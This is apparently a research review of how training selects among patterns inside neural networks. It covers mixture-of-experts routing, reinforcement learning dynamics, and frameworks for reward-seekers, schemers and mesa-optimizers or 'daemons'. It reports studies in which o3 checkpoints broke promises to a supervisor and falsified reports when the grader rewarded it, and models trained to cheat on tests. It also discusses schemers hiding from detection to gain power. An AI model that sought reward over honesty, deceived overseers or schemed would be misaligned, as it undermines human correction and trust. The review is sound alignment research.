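The researchers also predicted that evenly matched circuits might coexist. They found clear examples in at least 6 of 200 runs, including one in which the network settled at 83% accuracy on new sums. Their explanation is incomplete because grokking can also occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency that favors the same circuits.

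All of these networks did arithmetic, and it is less clear that ordinary neurons drive each other to extinction. In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) gave each of 768 neurons in an image classifier a "population mass" that multiplied its weights, and updated the masses with replicator equations while gradient descent trained the network as usual. All masses started at 1 and none had fallen below 0.6 after training, so no neuron came close to dying out. Removing the 35% of neurons with the lowest masses then reduced accuracy from 98% to about 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%.

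This was a single run on a simple task, recognizing handwritten digits, and the researchers added the selection process themselves, so it can't show that gradient descent works this way. Their fitness measure also differs from the shared gradient because it used the absolute value of the derivative. A neuron scored well for having a large effect on the loss, even if the effect was harmful. The gradient keeps the sign of the derivative, so gradient descent can weaken a harmful part.

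### Strategies that share a circuit

Rival strategies can also depend on the same parts of a network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a third character that the network had to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

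This let the network find the answer in two ways. It could see which of the two characters matched the third and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could memorize each class's label and pick that label from the two in front of it. The researchers told these strategies apart by swapping the two labels in a test. A network that relied on the context would give the matching character's new label, while one that relied on memory would give the old one.

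In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while, but the memory strategy developed alongside it and eventually replaced it. The two competed over the first of the network's two layers, where each strategy needed the same components to do different jobs. The second layer stayed almost the same because both strategies used it to find the right label and copy that label to the output.

Because the two strategies shared this layer, in-context learning, which dominated early, depended on the memory strategy. When the researchers trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer of a network that had ended up using the memory strategy. In-context learning emerged more easily when a competing strategy was available, but it did not appear at all if the memory strategy had fully formed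 first.

Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning lost because matching two different drawings of the same character is harder than recalling a fixed label. When they made the matching drawings identical, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network. A small change in the data changed which strategy won, without any action by either strategy to preserve itself.

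### Experts that crowd out other experts

In these examples, competition did not stop the network from reducing its training loss, but it can in mixture-of-experts models such as Beam. In these models, a component called the router chooses the few experts that process each piece of text, and the same loss trains the router and all the experts.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reported that the router tended to settle on the same few experts, and that this imbalance was self-reinforcing. An expert that the router happens to choose more often gets more training, which makes it better, so the router chooses it even more. An expert gets no gradient from text that the router sends elsewhere, so it doesn't learn from that text. If two identical experts start with 55% and 45% of the text, the first learns faster, and the gap may widen until the second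 gets almost no text.

In a language model with 256 experts, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 39.8. A correction that spread the load lowered perplexity to about 35.6. In the same series of experiments, a balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the imbalance had removed the entire benefit of having eight times as many experts.

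This is a clear case of a self-reinforcing pattern under a single gradient. The shared-gradient argument does not account for it because a derivative measures only the effect of a small change to the current network, not how good a neglected expert would become with more training. Each update can lower the loss while the whole sequence leads to a worse network. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) uses a two-expert model to examine whether the router's formula and positive feedback alone are enough to turn an even split of the load abruptly into a lopsided one.

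A neglected expert can also take a long time to recover, even if it becomes the better choice. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyzed this for routers that turn scores into probabilities with the standard softmax formula. For two experts, the probability p of choosing the neglected one follows

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²·Δg

where Δg is its advantage over the other expert. A small p slows recovery in two ways. The expert has little effect on the output, so the gradient barely changes its score, and a change in its score barely moves a probability that is close to zero. With a constant advantage of 1, an expert needs about 54 time units to get from 1% to 50%, and about 506 units if it starts at 0.1%. Under the replicator equation the same climbs would take 4.6 and 6.9 units.

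With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster under some conditions. Xu and colleagues also proved that no expert's probability goes to zero in a simplified model where the experts can learn freely and share one target, although collapse in that model can last a long time.

### How engineers keep experts in use

Shazeer and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by adding a penalty to the loss. It rose when the router relied on some experts more than others, and a second penalty evened out the number of examples each expert received. Later models commonly use a simpler penalty, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives as

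L_aux = n·Σ f_i·P_i

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of text sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to it. If four experts share the work equally, the penalty is 1. If one expert does everything, it is 4. The training program multiplies the penalty by a small constant and adds it to the ordinary loss.

The size of that constant is a compromise. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the penalty both prevents collapse and keeps the computers that host different experts equally busy. A model may do better if some experts handle more text than others, but the hardware runs best with an even load. If the penalty is too strong, it interferes with learning to predict text. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) warns that this conflict can slow training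 or limit the quality of the final model.

*Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) describes the same compromise as a congestion game, in which text spreads across experts much as drivers spread across roads. An expert becomes less attractive as its share of the text grows. Suppose one of two experts is better by 0.2, and each expert's congestion penalty equals its share of the text. If we ignore the full model's term for randomness, the text splits 60–40, because the two experts are then equally good after the penalty. Without the penalty, all of the text would go to the better expert.

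In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative that does not change the loss. Their method, Loss-Free Balancing, gives each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score when it decides where to send text. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* explains, the training program adjusts these bonuses after each batch without using a gradient, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underloaded ones.

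Both approaches are simple forms of central control, and they work because the program only has to count how much text each expert receives. Engineers have no comparable count for most circuits or habits of reasoning, which have no clear boundaries and can share weights. Xu and colleagues note that even when the overall load looks balanced, the router may still send each particular kind of text to the same few experts.

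### Where the gradient has nothing to measure

In all of these cases, parts gained influence by reducing the training loss or its penalty on weights. Even the favored experts came to dominate because they were improving at prediction. The shared-gradient argument is therefore right that a part gets no direct reward for making the training loss worse. But it is a much weaker guarantee that the parts will behave well, because the training loss covers only situations that occur in training.

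Suppose both parts of the two-part model have a c of 1 in training but opposite effects in some untested situation, where each unit of part one's strength adds 1 to the output and each unit of part two's subtracts 1. If they start at strengths of 0.01 and 0.03, they end at 0.25 and 0.75, with zero training error. The output in the untested situation is then −0.5. If the starting strengths were reversed, it would be +0.5. The gradient doesn't distinguish these two networks, because they have the same loss. Weight decay doesn't change the ratio between the strengths either.

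In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, both of the transformer's strategies could give the right answer on the training data, and only the test with swapped labels showed that the network had changed from one to the other. A developer who watched only training accuracy could have missed the change. The memorizing and generalizing circuits that Varma and colleagues studied also agreed on the training examples but gave different answers elsewhere.

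When strategies achieve the same loss, other factors determine which one prevails. In these experiments, they included a strategy's initial strength, how fast it was learned, the weights it required and whether it could share a circuit with another strategy. None of these factors depends on whether people would approve of what a circuit does in new situations. They don't favor bad behavior either, so a harmful pattern that spreads this way is more likely to be an accident than a sign that part of the network successfully resisted training.

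A network may contain circuits that are active only in situations outside the training data. These circuits have no effect on the loss, so the gradient neither strengthens nor weakens them. Weight decay would gradually remove such a circuit if its weights did nothing else. But if the same weights also help reduce the training loss, the gradient maintains them, and the untested behavior can persist.

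The argument also assumes that training calculates the derivative accurately, but reinforcement learning has to estimate it from a limited number of rewarded attempts. It also assumes that the network doesn't influence which situations training covers, which would be false if the network were gradient hacking.

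## How does reinforcement learning select among patterns of thought in one model?

When a language model learns to predict text, a passage of 2,000 tokens produces 2,000 separate errors, and backpropagation traces each one to the parameters responsible. Reinforcement learning gives much less detailed feedback. If the model writes a 2,000-token solution, the grader typically returns one number for the whole attempt. GRPO turns that number into a score and applies the same score to every token.

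Backpropagation still computes how each parameter affected the probability of the words the model wrote, but it can't identify which of those words led to the reward. A pointless paragraph in a successful solution and the cognitive pattern that produced it therefore both get credit, much as the rule Idle did in Holland's classifier systems.

Averaging over many attempts removes some of this error. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A habit that appears in one success and three failures gets no net push, because the scores sum to zero. A habit that appears in both successes and one failure gets about +2.9, even if it did nothing to cause the successes. Later batches will tend to cancel that push if the link was a coincidence, but not if the habit reliably accompanies success.

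Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to a Soviet experiment, begun in 1959, in which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got spotted coats and floppy ears. They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of a reward, and some answers also had a trait that the reward ignored. Training made the trait more common when better answers were more likely to have it, and rarer when worse answers were more likely to have it. One remedy they suggest is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the trait appears, but developers can only do this for traits they already know to look for.

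### When learning follows the replicator equation

Some learning rules reproduce the replicator equation exactly in the limit of very small steps. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in 1997 for a rule called cross-learning. In Garrido-Merchán's description of the rule, a learner picks an action and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. The action's probability p then rises by α·u·(1 − p), where α is the step size, and the probability of every other action shrinks by the fraction α·u.

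With two actions, A comes up with probability p and then gains α·r_A·(1 − p) on average. B comes up with probability 1 − p, and A then loses α·r_B·p on average. The expected change in p is therefore

α·p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. As the steps get smaller, the luck of individual draws averages out and the learner follows the equation over any fixed period. With larger steps, luck matters. If α is 0.1 and A starts at 1%, a single try that pays 0.6 raises A to about 7%, while a try of B that pays 0.5 lowers A only to 0.95%. A few lucky draws can therefore establish an action that isn't the best one.

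Language models don't learn by this rule. In an ordinary policy gradient, each action has a score, the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training moves the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward. With two actions, this gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(r_A − r_B)

Xu and colleagues derived this equation for a neglected expert. A rare pattern of thought spreads just as slowly, largely because the model seldom tries it, so its score barely changes.

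A variant called the natural policy gradient removes this obstacle. It measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. For two actions, this means dividing the slope with respect to A's log-odds, p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B), by p(1 − p). The log-odds then grow at a constant rate of r_A − r_B, the same as under the replicator equation.

GRPO is closer to the ordinary policy gradient. The formula that Reflection used to predict how Beam's behavior would change in training is

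dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that show a behavior, L is its log-odds, g is its advantage in reward and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. This is the ordinary policy gradient written in terms of log-odds. Reflection found that a behavior's prevalence before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted the outcome better than prevalence alone. Its comparison covered 318 training runs. A behavior that is common before this stage can therefore disappear during it, and a rare one can take over, provided that it isn't too rare for the model to try.

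Some implementations also reward the model for keeping its choices varied. Garrido-Merchán shows that in a related learning rule, this reward adds a second term to the replicator equation, which works like mutation, pushing all options toward equal shares. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and the weight on variety is also 0.1, A's share levels off at 73% and B never disappears.

Without enough variety, even correct methods can die out. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation with random noise for competing solutions to the same problems. In that equation, a solution becomes less common whenever its advantage is below a threshold, which can happen even to a correct solution. Correct methods that are difficult and specialized can become rarer while easier, more widely useful ones spread.

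These equations all assume that training can adjust each option's probability separately. In a real language model, the options share parameters, so reinforcing a pattern on one problem also changes how often it appears on others. This has an important effect on which patterns training selects.

### Patterns that get themselves selected

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to AI motivations in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training searches through a vast number of possible policies and keeps those that perform well. Some of those policies might seek influence, and perform well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Christiano worried that many different goals would lead to this behavior, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. The essay described this as a possibility and didn't offer a way to calculate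 which patterns training would select.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, tried to make predictions about AI motivations more systematic. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, each with some influence. A pattern is influential if, in many contexts, the AI would act substantially differently without it. Their central principle is that training favors a pattern to the extent that the actions it leads to increase its influence.

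To apply the principle, they draw a causal graph. In their example, a coding AI gets a reward equal to the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that rates the answer. Arrows run from the AI's actions to passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, from there to reward, and from reward to influence after training ends. One can predict how well a pattern will do by working out which actions it would produce and following the arrows.

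Suppose one of ten tests wrongly fails correct code. A pattern that aims at correct code passes nine tests, while a pattern that aims at passing tests passes all ten. The second pattern gains influence at the expense of the first, which the developers wanted. The graph can also show when a strange aim would succeed. For example, a pattern might aim to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it edits the file, it gains nothing, because the reward used in training doesn't change. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, so it does as well as any other pattern that passes them.

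Mallen and Shlegeris identify several types of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward in this example. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, aim at being selected or at something that directly causes it. Schemers have a long-term goal that lies beyond training, such as making paperclips, and seek influence because it would help them reach it. A "kludge" produces the same behavior through a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when there are tests and flattering the reader when there is one.

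If these possibilities all lead to the same actions in training, we can't tell them apart by observing the AI there, but they could lead to very different actions afterward. Schemers would probably try to gain long-term power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers might keep following whatever local pressures they face, which makes them somewhat easier to control. A kludge's behavior would depend on its ingredients, and many kludges would keep acting much as they did in training.

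Reward can't determine which of these types emerges. That depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which are all the reasons other than reward that make some patterns more likely than others. The most important one now is probably what the model learned from human text. Many current models seem to finish training without ever discovering certain ways to cheat that would have earned reward.

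The other priors don't all favor the same type. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special ones, which favors fitness-seeking and scheming over kludges. There are far more possible long-term goals than possible forms of fitness-seeking, which favors scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for reward. A reward-seeker is faster because it can skip that step, and narrow habits are faster still. A schemer that only ever has occasion to earn reward might also gradually lose the rest of its motivation and become a plain reward-seeker. These considerations probably can't be added up without measuring them.

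Developers can also change the outcome by fixing the tests so that correct code earns the most reward. Or they can change the instructions to match the reward, which is called inoculation prompting. For example, they can tell the model during training that exploiting a faulty test is allowed. Exploiting the test is then no longer disobedience, so training doesn't weaken the model's habit of following instructions.

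The model leaves out reflection, which could matter more than selection. An AI that thinks about its own aims may revise them without any reward for doing so. AIs that keep memories and learn from one another could also acquire motivations after training, as people acquire them from their culture.

### Why varied training might favor reasoning about reward

For many purposes, the least worrying outcome is the kludge, a collection of narrow motivations. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motivation for each may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a kludge to become harder to produce as the number of tasks grows. When the model faces a new kind of task for which it has no habit, a general motive that leads it to work out what will be rewarded has an advantage, and training strengthens that motive.

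The post that introduced the *Physics of RL* model puts this argument into equations. Each attempt at a task follows one of two routes. On the reward-seeking route, the AI reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. On the local route, it uses a heuristic specific to that kind of task. Each route has a skill level that determines how much reward it earns, and the route that earns more becomes more common. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, summarizes the framework: when a behavior is highly rewarded, the AI becomes more skilled at it, and the motivation behind it strengthens while other motivations weaken.

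With one kind of task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher skill (the skill gap) and the local heuristic doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if its skill improves faster, a property *Physics of RL* calls learnability. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. This creates the same self-reinforcing loop as in mixture-of-experts models, so if the two routes are otherwise identical, the one the model happens to use more often pulls ahead.

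When a model is trained on many kinds of task, it also matters whether a pattern of thought transfers between them. A trick for sorting lists is unlikely to help with writing emails, but practice at reasoning about reward in one environment may help in another, and so may the inclination to reason that way.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose reward-seeking initially earns 0.2 more reward than the local heuristic in every environment, and this lead shrinks by about 1% per time unit as the heuristic improves. Under the ordinary policy gradient, reward-seeking comes to guide most attempts in a single environment only if it starts in at least about 3% of them. Now suppose each update also has a tenth of its effect in every other environment, while the local heuristics don't transfer. If reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of attempts, it then needs about 245 environments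 to come to guide most attempts. If it starts in 0.01%, it needs about 2,500.

In this calculation, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a relationship of the same general form in its simulations, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales. But the outcome depends heavily on the learning rule. Under the replicator equation, even the pattern that starts at 0.01% would take over in a single environment.

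The prediction that variety favors reward-seeking assumes that reward-seeking is, on average, more skillful than the direct route and transfers at least as well as direct skills do. The post's model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking route. That is probably false, since an AI that has worked out that the grader wants working code still has to write the code. Relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win, according to the post. But a commenter noted that thinking about reward adds overhead. If it only works by drawing on local skill, training may improve performance more by developing that skill and dropping the extra reasoning.

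Another comment raises a difficulty for the prediction that seems to me more basic. Arithmetic also transfers across many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favor general skills of every kind, including careful reasoning and following instructions. Whether it favors reward-seeking in particular depends on how much reward the model can gain by thinking about the grader that it couldn't gain by doing the task well.

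These quantities are measurable in principle. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several models and training setups. The Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used can attribute a change to selection after the fact, but it doesn't identify what made the trait advantageous or forecast the rest of a training run. The new framework is meant to identify the causes, so that developers could remove the pressure behind a harmful trait instead of suppressing the trait itself.

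### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

When a grader rewards what developers intend, an AI that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believed about its grader. They studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

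The researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what the grader preferred and what some other authority preferred. In one set, for example, the grader might favor double quotation marks in code and users single ones, with the preferences reversed in a second set. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared their code. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, the difference between them was large and positive.

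The two authorities had to conflict because, in earlier trials, a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style often concluded that users must like it too, so it could have been adopting the style to please users. The documents also never described how AIs behave, which ruled out simple imitation.

The team repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. This required 36 trained copies for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The model's preference between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

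In a test of honesty, which gave more striking results, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
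|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. It became almost entirely honest, but apparently only when it was convinced that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

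There are some reasons to trust the method. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which was which, although the user-pleasing version still slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

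The o3 trend was strong on short programming tasks and on the promise-breaking task, but weaker and less certain on two other evaluations. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or remembered more of them because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the trend.

The paper also cites evidence from Anthropic about why such a pattern would spread. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. We would expect this if training had strengthened the representation because it helped the model earn reward.

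### Why Olmo 3 didn't show the effect

On December 4, 2026, a programmer writing as vigji published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, an attempt to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developer has released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The programmer reported that the effect did not appear.

One possible explanation is that the method didn't work properly on this model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and warned that a null result on a new model could simply mean a poor setup. A model can also remember a fact when asked about it and still fail to use it while writing code. Kimi K2.5 had demonstrably learned to cheat, yet the method detected only a modest change, perhaps in part because the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership. But Redwood's researchers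 had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less thoroughly, so the modest change may have been accurate.

Alternatively, Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too limited to produce reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints came from a major company's effort to push capabilities as far as possible. If *Physics of RL* is right, a model trained on a narrower range of tasks would keep relying on local heuristics, especially if it rarely reasoned about graders to begin with.

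The order of training stages may also matter. The paper *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model remarks that it may be undergoing a test. Such remarks became much more common when the model learned from example answers, almost disappeared when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and became more common again during reinforcement learning. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency in the 32-billion-parameter version. A model needs some awareness of graders before it can seek their approval, though recognizing a test is not the same as trying to please whoever grades it. The preference stage may have made reward-seeking so rare that the later stage had little of it to reinforce. The doubling also shows that reinforcement learning changed how this family of models thinks about evaluation,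 which counts against the idea that it was too weak to have any effect.

The simplest explanation is that training runs differ. The rising trend comes from one run of one family of models, and the theory doesn't imply that every run should produce a reward-seeker. Telling these explanations apart would require a positive control. If someone trained Olmo 3 to cheat on tests and the method then detected a large change, the original null result would be much more convincing.

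### A selected pattern need not be an agent

The o3 experiment is good evidence that internal selection can change what drives a single AI's behavior. It involved one set of weights throughout, and no copies competed for survival, yet reasoning about the grader gained influence at the expense of other considerations. The experiment doesn't show that the network contains a separate reward-seeking part.

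Mallen and Shlegeris explicitly use "motivation" to describe what an AI does in response to its inputs, without claiming that any component inside the network corresponds to it. They count even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket" as a motivation. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, so the same model could seek reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

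It is also unclear what the separate part would be. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) once thought of circuits as units of selection that might act to protect themselves from gradient descent, but concludes in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that this picture assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as one circuit. The picture's predictions vary greatly with that answer. Selection among behaviors avoids this problem, because a researcher can count how often a model breaks its promises without knowing which parameters are responsible.

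Reward-seeking also doesn't in itself put a pattern in conflict with the training process, because a reward-seeker does whatever is rewarded, even to its own disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, although it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A pattern that seeks influence gives up the reward to avoid detection. The o3 experiments didn't include such an offer, and their measure of reward-seeking was designed not to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal.

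## Can a part of the system become an optimizer with its own goal?

Training can strengthen a habit, such as reasoning about the grader, without creating a separate part that pursues a goal. Some researchers worry that heavy optimization could also produce a new optimizer inside the system that searches for ways to reach its own goal. The idea began as an analogy with the evolution of human brains.

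### From human brains to optimization daemons

On December 31, 2003, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why people don't do what would spread their genes. Dai later reposted the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. He argued that evolution had tied human behavior to reproduction through hardwired desires and through beliefs that children learn early, such as that God wants people to be fertile. Birth control let people satisfy the desires without having children, and new ideas were spreading too fast for the old beliefs to block them. Dai expected a superintelligence to be able to bypass its designers' constraints just as easily.

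Dai also briefly considered a superintelligence made of several internal agents, and suggested designing the channels between them so that such ideas couldn't spread. Those agents exist from the start. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, describes how an optimizer could appear where there was none before. Natural selection optimized DNA so heavily that some of it came to specify brains, which can plan. The goals of those brains were at first aligned with reproduction but later diverged from it.

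The page's AI example concerns a system that heavily optimizes something inside itself. A daemon suddenly takes over the AI, and its goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The page gives no mechanism for the takeover, but it lists four conditions and asks for at least one of them to hold wherever there is optimization pressure:

1. The pressure is knowably and reliably too weak to create a daemon.
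2. The thing under optimization is too limited to contain a daemon. (One example is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.)
3. The AI understands optimization well enough to avoid creating mechanisms outside itself that reason.
4. The AI creates only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties, so that, for example, the same shutdown button stops them.

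Arbital judged that the first condition seemed true of all systems at the time, though nobody could be sure. That condition is harder to rely on now that networks have been shown to learn to plan. The second doesn't obviously cover a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning and reads them back, because the text serves as a working memory. The last two assume that an AI deliberately designs its own parts, so they offer little protection if gradient descent produces the daemon.

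### The whole network or one of its parts

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that itself runs a search, using an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, which the paper calls the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues wanted this term to replace "optimization daemon", partly because the older term made the idea sound too human.

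The network's objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an AI learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and either goal would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an AI that had learned to look for red things would navigate skillfully to the wrong place.

This is a conflict between an AI and its developers. The parts of the network need not conflict with each other, because they may all help to find red things. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself and "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". Later writing often blurs this distinction. The LessWrong Wiki gives "optimization daemon" as an earlier name for the same concept, although Arbital's example of a daemon looks much more like a part that takes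 over the rest. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses "mesa-optimizer" in the original sense, for a whole model that plans instead of memorizing.

The hypothesis of a daemon inside the network requires several further assumptions. One part of the network must search with an objective of its own while the rest steers toward something else. The rest must also act on that part's answers without being able to check them fully. The part must survive training under a shared gradient, so it would have to do useful work, and its separate goal would have to make no difference in training. That could happen if situations that would reveal the goal never came up in training, or if the part recognized training and adjusted its behavior to it.

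Such a part might arise from the need to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior may require running something similar to human judgment, including motives for preferring one decision over another. A network that does not itself pursue money might then contain a process that works out how to get money, because the person it is modeling would do so. Hubinger and colleagues worried that the network could reuse this machinery for its own searches. The simulated motives would become a daemon's goal only if they also started guiding the network's actions outside the simulation.

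### When it pays to search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why training would produce search at all. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Training supplies P bits in total. It can spend them on tuning the network's behavior for each of N kinds of situation, or on building a search procedure that supplies x bits whenever the network runs. Building the procedure costs f(x) bits. Training then favors the x that maximizes

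(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term shrinks as N grows because training is spread over more situations, but the second doesn't shrink because the network can use its whole search on whichever situation it is in. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search, in bits | Tuning per situation, in bits | Total per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
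| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In the model, search is hardly worth building when there are two kinds of situation, but the system relies on it entirely when there are 200. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, while many real tasks share skills.

Other features of training also affect whether a network learns to search. A general maze-solving procedure takes less space to describe than a list of every turn through one long maze, so pressure toward simple solutions favors search. A penalty on running time favors ready-made rules instead. Gradient descent also has to reach the search procedure through a series of small improvements, which may be difficult if half a search procedure is useless. We can't tell from these factors what the search will aim at,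 or whether one part of the network will use it against the others.

### Would an efficient system contain daemons?

The intuition that a more efficient system would do without a daemon has proved surprisingly hard to turn into an argument. The reasoning is that a daemon uses some of its effort to pursue its own goal.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered whether part of a system can become an optimizer with its own goal in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017). In her example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can design the rocket itself or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reasons to supply a rocket that works, but they could also fill it with robots that serve the aliens' values.

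Taylor asked why the agent would do better by consulting the aliens. The agent is running the simulation, so whatever the aliens know is already somewhere in its own computation. An ideal agent could learn those facts directly and ignore the advice.

The trouble starts when it can't extract them. Taylor's example uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into an unpredictable string of ones and zeros. Suppose a rocket design works only if its hash begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but checking a given design is easy. The aliens know two working designs, one harmless and one treacherous, and they reveal only the treacherous one. The agent confirms that this design works and uses it because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery. A part can therefore exploit the rest of the system if it finds answers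 that the rest can verify as useful but can't find alone.

Twelve days later, in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor concluded that the ideal-agent argument probably fails in some cases. A capable agent might divide its goal into subgoals, assign each to a subagent, and let the subagents divide their work further. A goal could become corrupted at each division. On this view, even a maximally efficient agent contains daemons and spends some of its resources guarding against them.

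Taylor compared this to cancer in whales. Cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then can't gather food, and the cancer would need defenses against cancers of its own. Any organism that lives as whales do has to devote resources to such defenses, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with alternatives that would do the same things for different ends. Similarly, a daemon that took over an AI would have to control its own daemons.

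If security adds 10% overhead at every level of a hierarchy and the overhead compounds, ten levels need about 2.6 times as many resources as before. One commenter thought the real overhead would probably be manageable. Another doubted the whole account because low-level systems in the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to attempt a takeover. That is a fair objection to the idea that powerful optimization generally produces daemons, although the visual system may not be the kind of part that searches for plans.

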